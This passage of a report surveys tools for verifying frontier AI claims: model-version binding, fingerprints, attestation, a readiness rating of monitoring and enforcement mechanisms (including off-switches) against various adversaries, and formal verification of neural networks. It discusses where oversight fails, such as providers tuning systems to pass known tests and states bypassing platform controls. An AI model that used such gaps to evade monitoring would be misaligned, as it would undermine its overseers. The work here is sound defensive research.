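# Formal verification, verifiable computation, attestation, provenance and private audit for frontier AI: what is ready to deploy

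## What the tools have to prove, and how readiness is judged

AI verification means producing evidence that lets one party check another's claims about an AI system. Most of the interest is in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies train and serve from large data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders might want to check: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the results of evaluations, and the amount of computing hardware in use. It adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information. This condition makes verification hard. An assurance primitive is a basic technical tool that produces checkable evidence for one kind of claim.

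A language model consists mainly of weights (or parameters), which are numbers adjusted during training. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running the trained model is called inference. Software combines the input with the weights, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Customers of the largest models seldom have the weights. Instead, they send text and a model name to the provider through an application programming interface (API) and get text back.

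### A claim that outsiders cannot check

One claim the tools have to prove is that the model answering a customer is the one that outside evaluators tested. A published safety evaluation is of little use if the company now serves a different model under the same name. Users, auditors and regulators have no way to check this.

*Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way for users to identify a model from its one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a color". With forty answers, the method picks the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. When it was applied to 96 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model), 92 matched the advertised model. If the same 7.5% error rate applied there, about seven of the 96 would fail to match even if all of them served the advertised model, so the four mismatches don't prove that any provider substituted a different one.

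Tests like this can distinguish one model from another. They are much worse at detecting whether a model has changed since last month, and worse still when the provider wants to pass. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who can guess the questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). The model name in the API doesn't help either, because it is a claim and not a cryptographic attestation (*Ventor-QTest*, 2026).

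An auditor has more documents but gets stuck one step later, when trying to trace an API response back to the evaluation of the model version that produced it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found no way for an outsider to do this at any of them. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can call, and it received only partial credit because some dangerous-capability figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are maxima over several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 covers systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and nothing in the report connects the two.

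Seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety metrics, so neglect of testing does not explain the result. A single rater scored the companies from public material, but the zero is more reliable than the finer-grained scores because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples wherever every company scored zero.

A regulator must know which system its legal powers apply to. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

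They define the missing property as follows. Let *r(i; c)* be the system configuration (weights, standing instructions, filters, hardware and serving software) that a name *i* refers to in context *c* (time, user and region). The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r(i; c)* is the same for every *c* in *C*. A safety finding is "bound" only if the name it uses refers to some configuration and is stable wherever people rely on the finding. An unbound finding may be true of the system that evaluators tested, but nobody can determine which system that was.

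OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, but it changed for unknown reasons, so an auditor could not use it to check whether the tested model was still there. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt under six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times per name, with identical settings. Each name, including those of dated, supposedly frozen versions, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The weights may not have changed, since a new fingerprint may reflect only different hardware or serving software. OpenAI has not published the fingerprint's precise meaning and now marks the field as deprecated.

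### Five kinds of claim

Different claims need different evidence, and it helps to sort them before asking how good any tool is.

| What the claim concerns | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| How a model behaves | For every input in a stated range, the output stays within a stated limit | Formal verification |
| Which computation ran | These weights and this prompt produced this answer | Cryptographic proof; recomputation |
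| Where and in what software it ran | The server loaded this program and shut its operator out | Hardware attestation |
| Where a model or output came from | This model derives from that one; this image came from a generator | Provenance records; watermarks |
| What a confidential test found | The model reached this score on questions its developer never saw | Confidential computing; computation on encrypted data; added noise |

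Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Recomputation means running the same model on the same input again and comparing the outputs. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the software it has loaded. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Confidential computing runs whole workloads inside such environments.

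The claim about the tested model needs several of these at once. An auditor must know which weights the evaluators tested, that the same weights produced the answer, and that the instructions and filters around them have not changed. This would not show that the model is safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving those workings to another party, so for large models the evidence about behaviour still comes mostly from tests. Proof that the model in use is the one tested lets an auditor apply those test results to it.

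It is also the part engineers think they can deliver first. Proving which model version is running drew considerable attention at a May 2026 workshop hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the problem as apparently tractable with current methods and a solution as commercially useful, partly because developers want protection against insiders who tamper with a deployed model. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights.

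### The cryptographic parts

Nearly every tool in the table relies on a few older inventions. One of them, the cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is commonly 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A commitment uses this to fix data without revealing them. A developer publishes a hash of its weights today and cannot later pass off other weights as the originals. (With short or guessable data the developer mixes in a random number first, or outsiders could hash their guesses and compare.)

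The signer computes a digital signature from the message with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true.

A Merkle tree is a commitment to data too large to reread for every check. The owner of the weights cuts them into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. The owner can then prove that a piece belongs to the tree by supplying it with the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker recomputes the hashes up to the root and confirms that the root matches. Two terabytes of weights cut into one-megabyte pieces make two million pieces and 21 levels, so the checker needs 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes, in addition to the piece itself.

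The prover produces the evidence and the verifier checks it. Soundness means that a false claim passes the check only with negligible or stated probability.

A commitment such as a hash identifies the weights a claim is about, but showing that those weights produced an answer also requires cryptographic proof, recomputation or attestation. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies every deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they observed and conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. That conclusion seems too generous, because Replicate both reports the hash and runs the server, so the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files it names.

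### Frontier scale

Many of these methods work well on small models, so the size of the large ones decides a great deal. Take, as an illustration, a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes,

or 2 terabytes. An AI accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory holds a twenty-fifth of that, so 25 of them could just store the weights, with no room left to work. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current confidential computing is typically unsuited to practical large-scale use of models whose weights run to multiple terabytes.

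Providers shrink the model by quantisation, which stores its weights in fewer bits. At 8 bits the trillion-parameter model would need 1 terabyte, and at 4 bits half a terabyte. But rounding changes the weights, so a quantised model has a different hash and may answer differently. Customers see the same name, gpt-oss-120b, for OpenAI's published model at two competing hosting companies, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI runs it in a 4-bit format and Groq does not disclose the precision it uses.

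Many large models also have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation, but all the weights must still stay in memory, and the router's choices must also be verified.

The way models are served also makes them harder to verify. Servers process many customers' prompts together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes a token or sends it to another expert. The same input can therefore produce different outputs. Prompts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the server keeps intermediate results for all of them, so evidence about one answer may have to cover a very large computation. Models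 also change often. DeepSeek's API name deepseek-chat passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months, and each would have needed a new commitment and a new link to its evaluations.

### Four questions and three labels

A tool's readiness depends on the size of model it can handle, the overhead it adds, which adversary it resists and who can check the result. A method demonstrated on a million-parameter network has to scale up a millionfold to handle a trillion-parameter model. Overhead includes delay and engineering work as well as hardware, and it matters whether the provider incurs it once per model or for every answer.

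The adversary may be a host that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, an intruder who alters the weights, or a government with the chips in its own building. Opinions differ most about governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. It also matters who can check the evidence, because evidence that only the provider can read is useful for the provider's own security but does not help a sceptical customer.

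Each tool has one of three readiness labels for a given use and adversary, so the same chip feature can have different labels for different jobs. A tool is production-ready if a large provider already uses it for the named purpose, outsiders can check the evidence, and the adversary it is meant to resist is stated. It is partial if it works in service or at realistic size but lacks scale, can't be checked by outsiders, or doesn't resist the relevant adversary. It is research if it exists only on small models, in prototypes or on paper.

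### Ansari's taxonomy

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) applies a similar discipline to twenty mechanisms for governing AI at inference. Some monitor what a system does, some verify the monitoring, and some enforce limits. The evidence is vendor documentation from Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI, captured in May 2026.

The scale has four points. "Currently deployable" means that the underlying commercial product or feature is in production at a major provider. "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs two to three years of integration or scaling, "requires R&D" means that key components are missing and the work will take five to ten years, and "speculative" means that the mechanism is only an academic concept. Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve types of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles: the developer,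 the deployer who runs the model for others, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. The table gives the readiness ratings and the ratings against two of the twelve adversaries.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Against a low-capability user | Against a high-capability, state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | | |
| Token and usage accounting | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
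| Workload classification from expert activity | Near-term | Partial | Inadequate |
| Cache and reasoning-token accounting | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Tracking of the region that served a request | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Power and cost monitoring per inference | Speculative | Inadequate | Inadequate |
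| **Verification** | | | |
| Attested inference in a trusted execution environment | Near-term | Not applicable | Partial |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Requires R&D | Not applicable | Inadequate |
| Hardware-backed certificate per output | Requires R&D | Not applicable | Inadequate |
| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Deployable | Adequate | Partial |
| Reporting of capability evaluations | Deployable | Not applicable | Inadequate |
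| Logs of retrieved sources and citations | Deployable | Partial | Inadequate |
| Readable reasoning traces | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| **Enforcement** | | | |
| Licensing and access control | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Output filtering | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Limits on where inference runs | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Deployable | Adequate | Partial |
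| Permission rules for agents' actions | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Tool authorisation and sandboxing | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |
| Off-switch | Deployable | Adequate | Inadequate |

Fifteen of the twenty have a substrate in production. None is adequate against a state-level deployer, and only three are partially adequate, mainly because a state can run the model on its own servers, outside the platform that provides the meters, filters and access controls. Fine-tuning is a separate weakness, because someone who retrains a model can remove the behaviour on which some safeguards depend. Ansari rates output filtering inadequate against a fine-tuner of even medium capability, though controls outside the model may still work.

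In the row of failures, zero-knowledge proofs rate as inadequate against a state because no vendor offers them. That rating is not evidence that a state could forge one. Ansari does not find signed tool calls inadequate against any adversary, but the provider signs them so that its API can recognise its earlier output when a customer sends it back. The finding overstates their value when the provider is the party under suspicion, because the provider holds the signing key.

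The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater scored only seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more heavily and 0.53 when unweighted. With seven items, changing a single rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13. The adversary ratings had no second rater.

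The fifteen establish that a regulator could ask for these features soon and expect to get them. Ansari says explicitly that the readiness scale leaves open whether the features would prove anything. Evaluation reporting counts as deployable because vendors sell tools that run tests and report scores, but none of them signs the results, so a reader has to trust that the report is honest. A cryptographically checkable version would rate as "requires R&D". Regional tracking records where a provider admitted and routed a request, which may not be where the chips that answered it are. With attestation, the gap is in access to the technology. Google and Amazon sell trusted execution environments and NVIDIA builds the feature into its accelerators, but in May 2026 none of the four vendors exposed it through its inference API, so a customer could not have used it to check which model had answered.

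## Mathematical proof about a neural network's behaviour

Even a customer who knows exactly which model is answering doesn't know how it will behave on the next question. Tests help, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody tested.

To state such a claim, let *f* be the network with its weights fixed, *X* a set of inputs and *P* a property of the output. The claim is:

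for every *x* in *X*, *P*(*f*(*x*)) holds.

For example, *X* might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and *P* might require the network to rank "stop sign" above every other label. An input in *X* for which the network violates *P* is a counterexample, and it refutes the claim. A sound verification tool never proves a false claim, and a complete one, given unlimited time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

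### Bounding a small network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is relu(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Two neurons with one input are enough to show how the proofs work:

*y* = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1), for *x* in [0, 2].

The property to prove is *y* ≥ −0.5. It is true because *y* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. But nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a tool has to calculate bounds instead.

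The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value for each quantity forward through the network:

1. *x* lies in [0, 2], so relu(*x*) lies in [0, 2].
2. *x* − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so relu(*x* − 1) lies in [0, 1].
3. *y* is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The bound *y* ≥ −1 is correct but too weak to prove the property. It combines relu(*x*) = 0, which requires *x* = 0, with relu(*x* − 1) = 1, which requires *x* = 2. Intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same *x*.

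Splitting the range at *x* = 1 fixes this. On [0, 1], relu(*x*) lies in [0, 1] and relu(*x* − 1) is 0, so *y* ≥ 0. On [1, 2], relu(*x*) lies in [1, 2] and relu(*x* − 1) lies in [0, 1], so *y* ≥ 1 − 1 = 0. The two halves cover the whole range, so this proves that *y* ≥ −0.5 throughout it.

Linear bound propagation avoids the split by keeping track of *x*. It traps each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. On [0, 2], relu(*x*) is exactly *x*. The sum inside the other neuron, *z* = *x* − 1, changes sign, so a line can only approximate relu(*z*). The line from 0 at *z* = −1 to 1 at *z* = 1 lies on or above relu(*z*) throughout, which gives relu(*x* − 1) ≤ *x*/2. Hence

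*y* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0.

Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below relu(*z*), so *y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 1). Setting α = 0 gives *y* ≤ 2, and setting α = 1 gives *y* ≤ 1, which is exact. The CROWN algorithm propagates such lines through a whole network, and α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes.

Every neuron whose sum can change sign adds some slack. In the example, the upper line gives 0.5 at *x* = 1, where the true value is 0. In a deep network the slack builds up from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to prove anything.

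### Splitting, and why it can take too long

Tools deal with the slack by branch and bound. They compute bounds for all of *X*, and if these don't prove *P*, they look for a counterexample. If they find none, they split the problem in two, either by dividing the input range or by assuming that one neuron's sum is positive in one branch and negative in the other. Splitting on a neuron's sign makes that neuron exactly linear in each branch, which removes its slack. The tool then repeats this on every branch it hasn't proved. Once it has fixed the sign of every neuron's sum, the network is linear and an exact answer is easy to compute.

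But the number of branches can grow exponentially. If a network adds up *n* copies of the example, each with its own input, interval bounds give *y* ≥ −*n*. Cutting one input at 1 raises the bound by only 1, so the proof has to cut all *n* inputs, which makes 2ⁿ boxes. Twenty copies need 1,048,576. Splitting on neurons has the same worst case, since *n* neurons that can each take either sign have up to 2ⁿ sign combinations.

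Better bounds can help a great deal, and linear bounds would handle all *n* copies without any splits. But no known method is fast on every network. ReLU neurons can encode a logical formula so that some input violates the property exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A complete tool that was always fast would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether such an assignment exists, and every known algorithm for that problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

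### The 2026 competition

The best record of how well the tools work in practice comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often under two minutes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

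The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics chip. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT solved 2,679 problems and NeuralSAT 2,637. Marabou, a well-known older tool, did not enter.

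The 94% figure makes the field look slightly better than it is, because nearly a third of the problems concern networks with about 4,000 parameters. Without those problems, the winner's share falls to 91%. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
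| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

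ACAS Xu shows the method at its best. Its 45 networks each take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and score five possible turn advisories. Each property specifies which advisory a network should or shouldn't give in a given region of inputs. Each network has 300 neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. When researchers first tackled these problems, the slowest ran for days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

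A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only one pixel change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are a hundredth of the size, in most cases because the property was false.

Training can also make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The most provable of these labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays the same for only 66.0% when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. When the permitted change is four times as large, the figures for the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Proof can still be slow even for these networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994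 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time. In theory there is always a similar network that even interval bounds can handle, but *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that constructing it is likely to take exponential effort.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that the organisers scored as wrong, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers can easily catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so false proofs are much harder to catch. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The people who set those problems had already removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it is better at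 transformers. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Even a correct proof usually concerns an idealised network. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but chips round the numbers they compute. Ladner and colleagues note that when a network only just satisfies or violates a property, the verdict can depend on the software version and the processor. A proof about the original weights also does not carry over to a quantised version.

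### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, and their central operation, attention, is hard to bound. Attention mixes information between tokens, using strengths that the model computes from the tokens themselves, so every layer multiplies many pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. For example, if *a* and *b* each lie in [−1, 1], the best linear bounds on *ab* at *a* = *b* = 0 are −1 and 1, although the true product is 0.

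The transformers in the competition are tiny as a result. The α,β-CROWN team built two, with two or three layers each, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. They classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy. The properties allow each pixel to change by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A model with one trillion parameters is about 13 million times as large as the larger one.

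Proofs about language models now cover parts of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves claims about how GPT-2's attention heads behave when the input varies slightly. Its method tracks possible values using curved sets called polynomial zonotopes, whereas the older method CROWN uses straight-line bounds. In the second layer, with a perturbation of 0.001, it certifies 47.9% of the queries of one type, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. The test used five text samples and 480 queries. The results cover only attention in two of GPT-2's twelve layers and are far from proving what the model will write.

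*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead makes a narrower claim about a circuit, a small group of components that together do one job, in this case closing quotation marks. The researchers first removed normalisation from a GPT-2-scale model and replaced some attention heads with short programs. A logic solver then verified a circuit with three connections on 1,280 prompts. The model's answers to those prompts could be checked just by running it, but the solver also checks the explanation of how the circuit works. The paper states that it does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

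More hardware would help with part of this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs keep the weights and the matrices of line slopes on a single chip, so memory limits the size of the network. Their method spreads the calculation over several chips, using techniques for training large models. That makes room for larger networks but doesn't tighten the bounds or reduce the number of branches. A trillion-parameter model is still about 8,000 times the size of the smallest GPT-2.

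### Guarantees that promise less

Some methods scale further because they give up certainty or coverage of every input. Randomised smoothing does so for classifiers. Given an input *x*, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that label comes up with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. Moving the input by a distance *r* shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the most this can do is lower the probability to

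Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*), so within that radius nobody can change the label. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size. However, estimating *p* takes many runs. If all of 100,000 noisy runs agree, *p* is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the network really is. A provider would have to run the network 100,000 times to certify one answer. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it covers small numerical changes to the input, not rewordings of a request.

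For language models, a more natural goal is to bound how often something goes wrong. If a model produces no unsafe answer to a million independently drawn prompts, the true failure rate on such prompts is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. At a billion requests a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures daily. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops verification methods for such rare events. It describes adapting older techniques to language models as an open challenge. One such technique is importance sampling, which deliberately draws more of the dangerous cases and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Such a bound holds for the distribution of prompts that the testers sampled, but an attacker can choose prompts differently.

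Another approach is to try to turn an understanding of the model into a proof of its average performance. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that reads *K* numbers and outputs the largest. Running the model on every possible sequence would prove its accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs for four positions and more than 10¹⁸ for ten. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's components produce its behaviour, can reduce this work. If researchers can explain what the attention does with each pair of numbers, a proof can check the pairs instead of every sequence.

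*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states the method formally. A program *V*(θ, *E*) takes the weights θ and an explanation *E* and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because *V* uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, but a bad explanation makes the bound useless. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to proofs that required less computation, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade the explanation's faithfulness.

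Gross and colleagues used a model with one layer and only attention. Even for this model, they failed to shorten the part of the proof that covers how the model turns the number it attends to into an answer. They also identified an obstacle that should get worse as models get larger. Any real network contains small deviations with no apparent pattern, and a worst-case proof has to assume that all of them push in the harmful direction at once. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which would no longer be proofs in the strict sense. Even a proved result about the average case would offer little protection against an attacker who looks for exceptions.

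### What would the property be?

Even if the problem of scale were solved, a developer would still have to write down *P*, the property to be proved. This is straightforward for an aircraft advisory or a voltage, because the outputs are numbers and engineers know which ones are acceptable. There is no comparable formal definition of "the answer does no harm" for text.

Rules about strings are easy to formalise, but they rarely address what people worry about. A developer could require that no answer contain a particular password, and a simple filter would enforce this without any proof about the network. Harm depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. Instructions for disabling an alarm are useful to both an electrician and a burglar. Someone can also divide a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, so that each answer satisfies *P* even though the answers taken together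 do not.

One way to get a formal property is to have a second neural network, the judge, score the model's answers for harm and define *P* as "the judge's harm score is below 0.1". This is precise enough that a tool could in principle prove it, but the proof would carry over the judge's mistakes. Training the model to satisfy the judge could make this worse by steering the model towards harmful answers that the judge scores as safe.

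The input set *X* is no easier to define. The competition's safeNLP problems are a small example. Their designers took sentences such as "are you a robot?", where a chatbot should admit that it is one, and generated rewordings of each. They used a language model to convert the sentences into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box around each family of rewordings. The property to check is that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. Tools solve all 1,080 of these problems, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the language model that produced them.

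### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to address the problem of the network's size. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A proof might show, for example, that the probability of a blackout under a proposed schedule for a power grid is below one in a million. They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should be responsible for providing such guarantees, as the operators of other safety-critical systems are.

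In one approach, the large network outputs a schedule or a controller together with a proof, and a small, trusted program checks the proof before the output is used. The network itself then doesn't need to be verified. Checking is routine even when finding the proof is very hard, and the check is the same whatever the network's size.

The world model is the easiest part to criticise. A proof can be correct but irrelevant if the model leaves out something that matters, and nobody has a mathematical model of how a conversation changes what a person does next. Defenders can point out that engineers certify aircraft and power stations using imperfect models, with margins for what the models omit. This works because engineers understand the physics well and base the margins on long experience. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, whose outputs can affect almost anything.

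Whether a guaranteed system could compete is also doubtful. If it acts only when a proof exists, it will refuse most of what people now ask of chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues maintain that their approach could plausibly remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees. This seems most believable for narrow tasks where customers already pay for assurance. Someone must still write the specification, and if an AI system drafts it, people have to judge whether the formal text means what they intended.

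The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to build the necessary tools in its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. It also planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use them. In November 2025 ARIA dropped that part because frontier models were improving faster than it had expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It decided the money would do more good in a broader mathematical toolkit that the next generation of AI could use.

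Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann, the new programme director, sets out the revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. ARIA has a rolling call for proposals open but expects to fund only a few projects through it. The choice of fields fits the objection about world models. A program or a chip design is already a formal object, so a model of it can match it much more closely than a model can in medicine or politics. This choice also moves the programme further from the question of whether a chatbot's answers are safe.

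### Ratings

Formal verification is partly ready to deploy for numerical properties of small networks. The adversary is anyone who can choose inputs within *X*, and a correct proof shows that no such input violates the property. The tools have begun to reach ordinary engineers. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the winning tool in MATLAB, a widely used engineering program that has supported it since the R2026a release. Its availability in MATLAB is not evidence that a large provider relies on such proofs in service. Anyone who has the weights can repeat a proof, but they still have to trust the software.

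Mathematical proof about the behaviour of frontier language models is rated "research". Proofs so far cover only fragments of GPT-2, and the claims that regulators care about most have not yet been defined as formal properties that could be proved.

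## Verified software and hardware beneath the model

A language model's weights are only data. Ordinary programs store them, copy them onto the chips, multiply them by each customer's input and send back the answer. Someone who can alter those programs can steal the weights or serve a different model without changing the weights. Formal verification works much better on these programs than on the model, because engineers can write down what a file server or a memory manager should do.

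Programmers also build software from parts, and they can give each function a contract that states what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. To verify a function that calls another, a tool needs only the called function's contract, so engineers can build a large proof one function at a time. Training doesn't divide a neural network into parts with contracts.

### A worked example

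Suppose a company keeps its weights in a store, and a function called *allow* decides whether user *u* may read model *m* at time *t*. *G* is a list of grants, each with a user, a model and an expiry time. *R* is the set of users whose access the company has revoked. The specification is:

*allow*(*u*, *m*, *t*) is true exactly when *u* is not in *R* and *G* contains a grant (*u*, *m*, *e*) with *t* < *e*.

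The code has three steps:

1. If *u* is in *R*, return false.
2. Go through *G* one grant at a time. If a grant names *u* and *m* and expires after *t*, return true.
3. If no grants are left, return false.

The proof covers every way the function can end. If step 1 returns false, *u* is in *R*, so the specification also requires false. If step 2 returns true, *u* has passed step 1 and so is not in *R*, and the function has found the grant that the specification requires. For step 3, the proof needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass through the list. Here the invariant is that none of the grants examined so far matches. It holds at the start, when the function has examined nothing, and each pass preserves it because a match would have ended the function. When the list runs out, the invariant covers all of *G*, so false is correct.

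This argument holds for every user, model, time and list. With an automated verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust programs, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant next to the code, and a solver checks the cases. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the argument, and a small trusted program checks every step.

The proof depends on several assumptions. Every read must go through *allow*, and *u* must be the user making the request. The clock must be protected, because anyone who can set it back can revive an expired grant. *G* and *R* must not change during the check, because if a revocation arrives between steps 1 and 2, the function may return true for a user who is by then in *R*. The compiler must translate the code correctly, and the processor must execute it correctly. The specification also doesn't forbid an authorised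 user from copying the weights elsewhere. Protecting weights takes much more than a correct access check. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, sets out 262 security controls for protecting them against organised criminals and insiders.

### Verified code already in service

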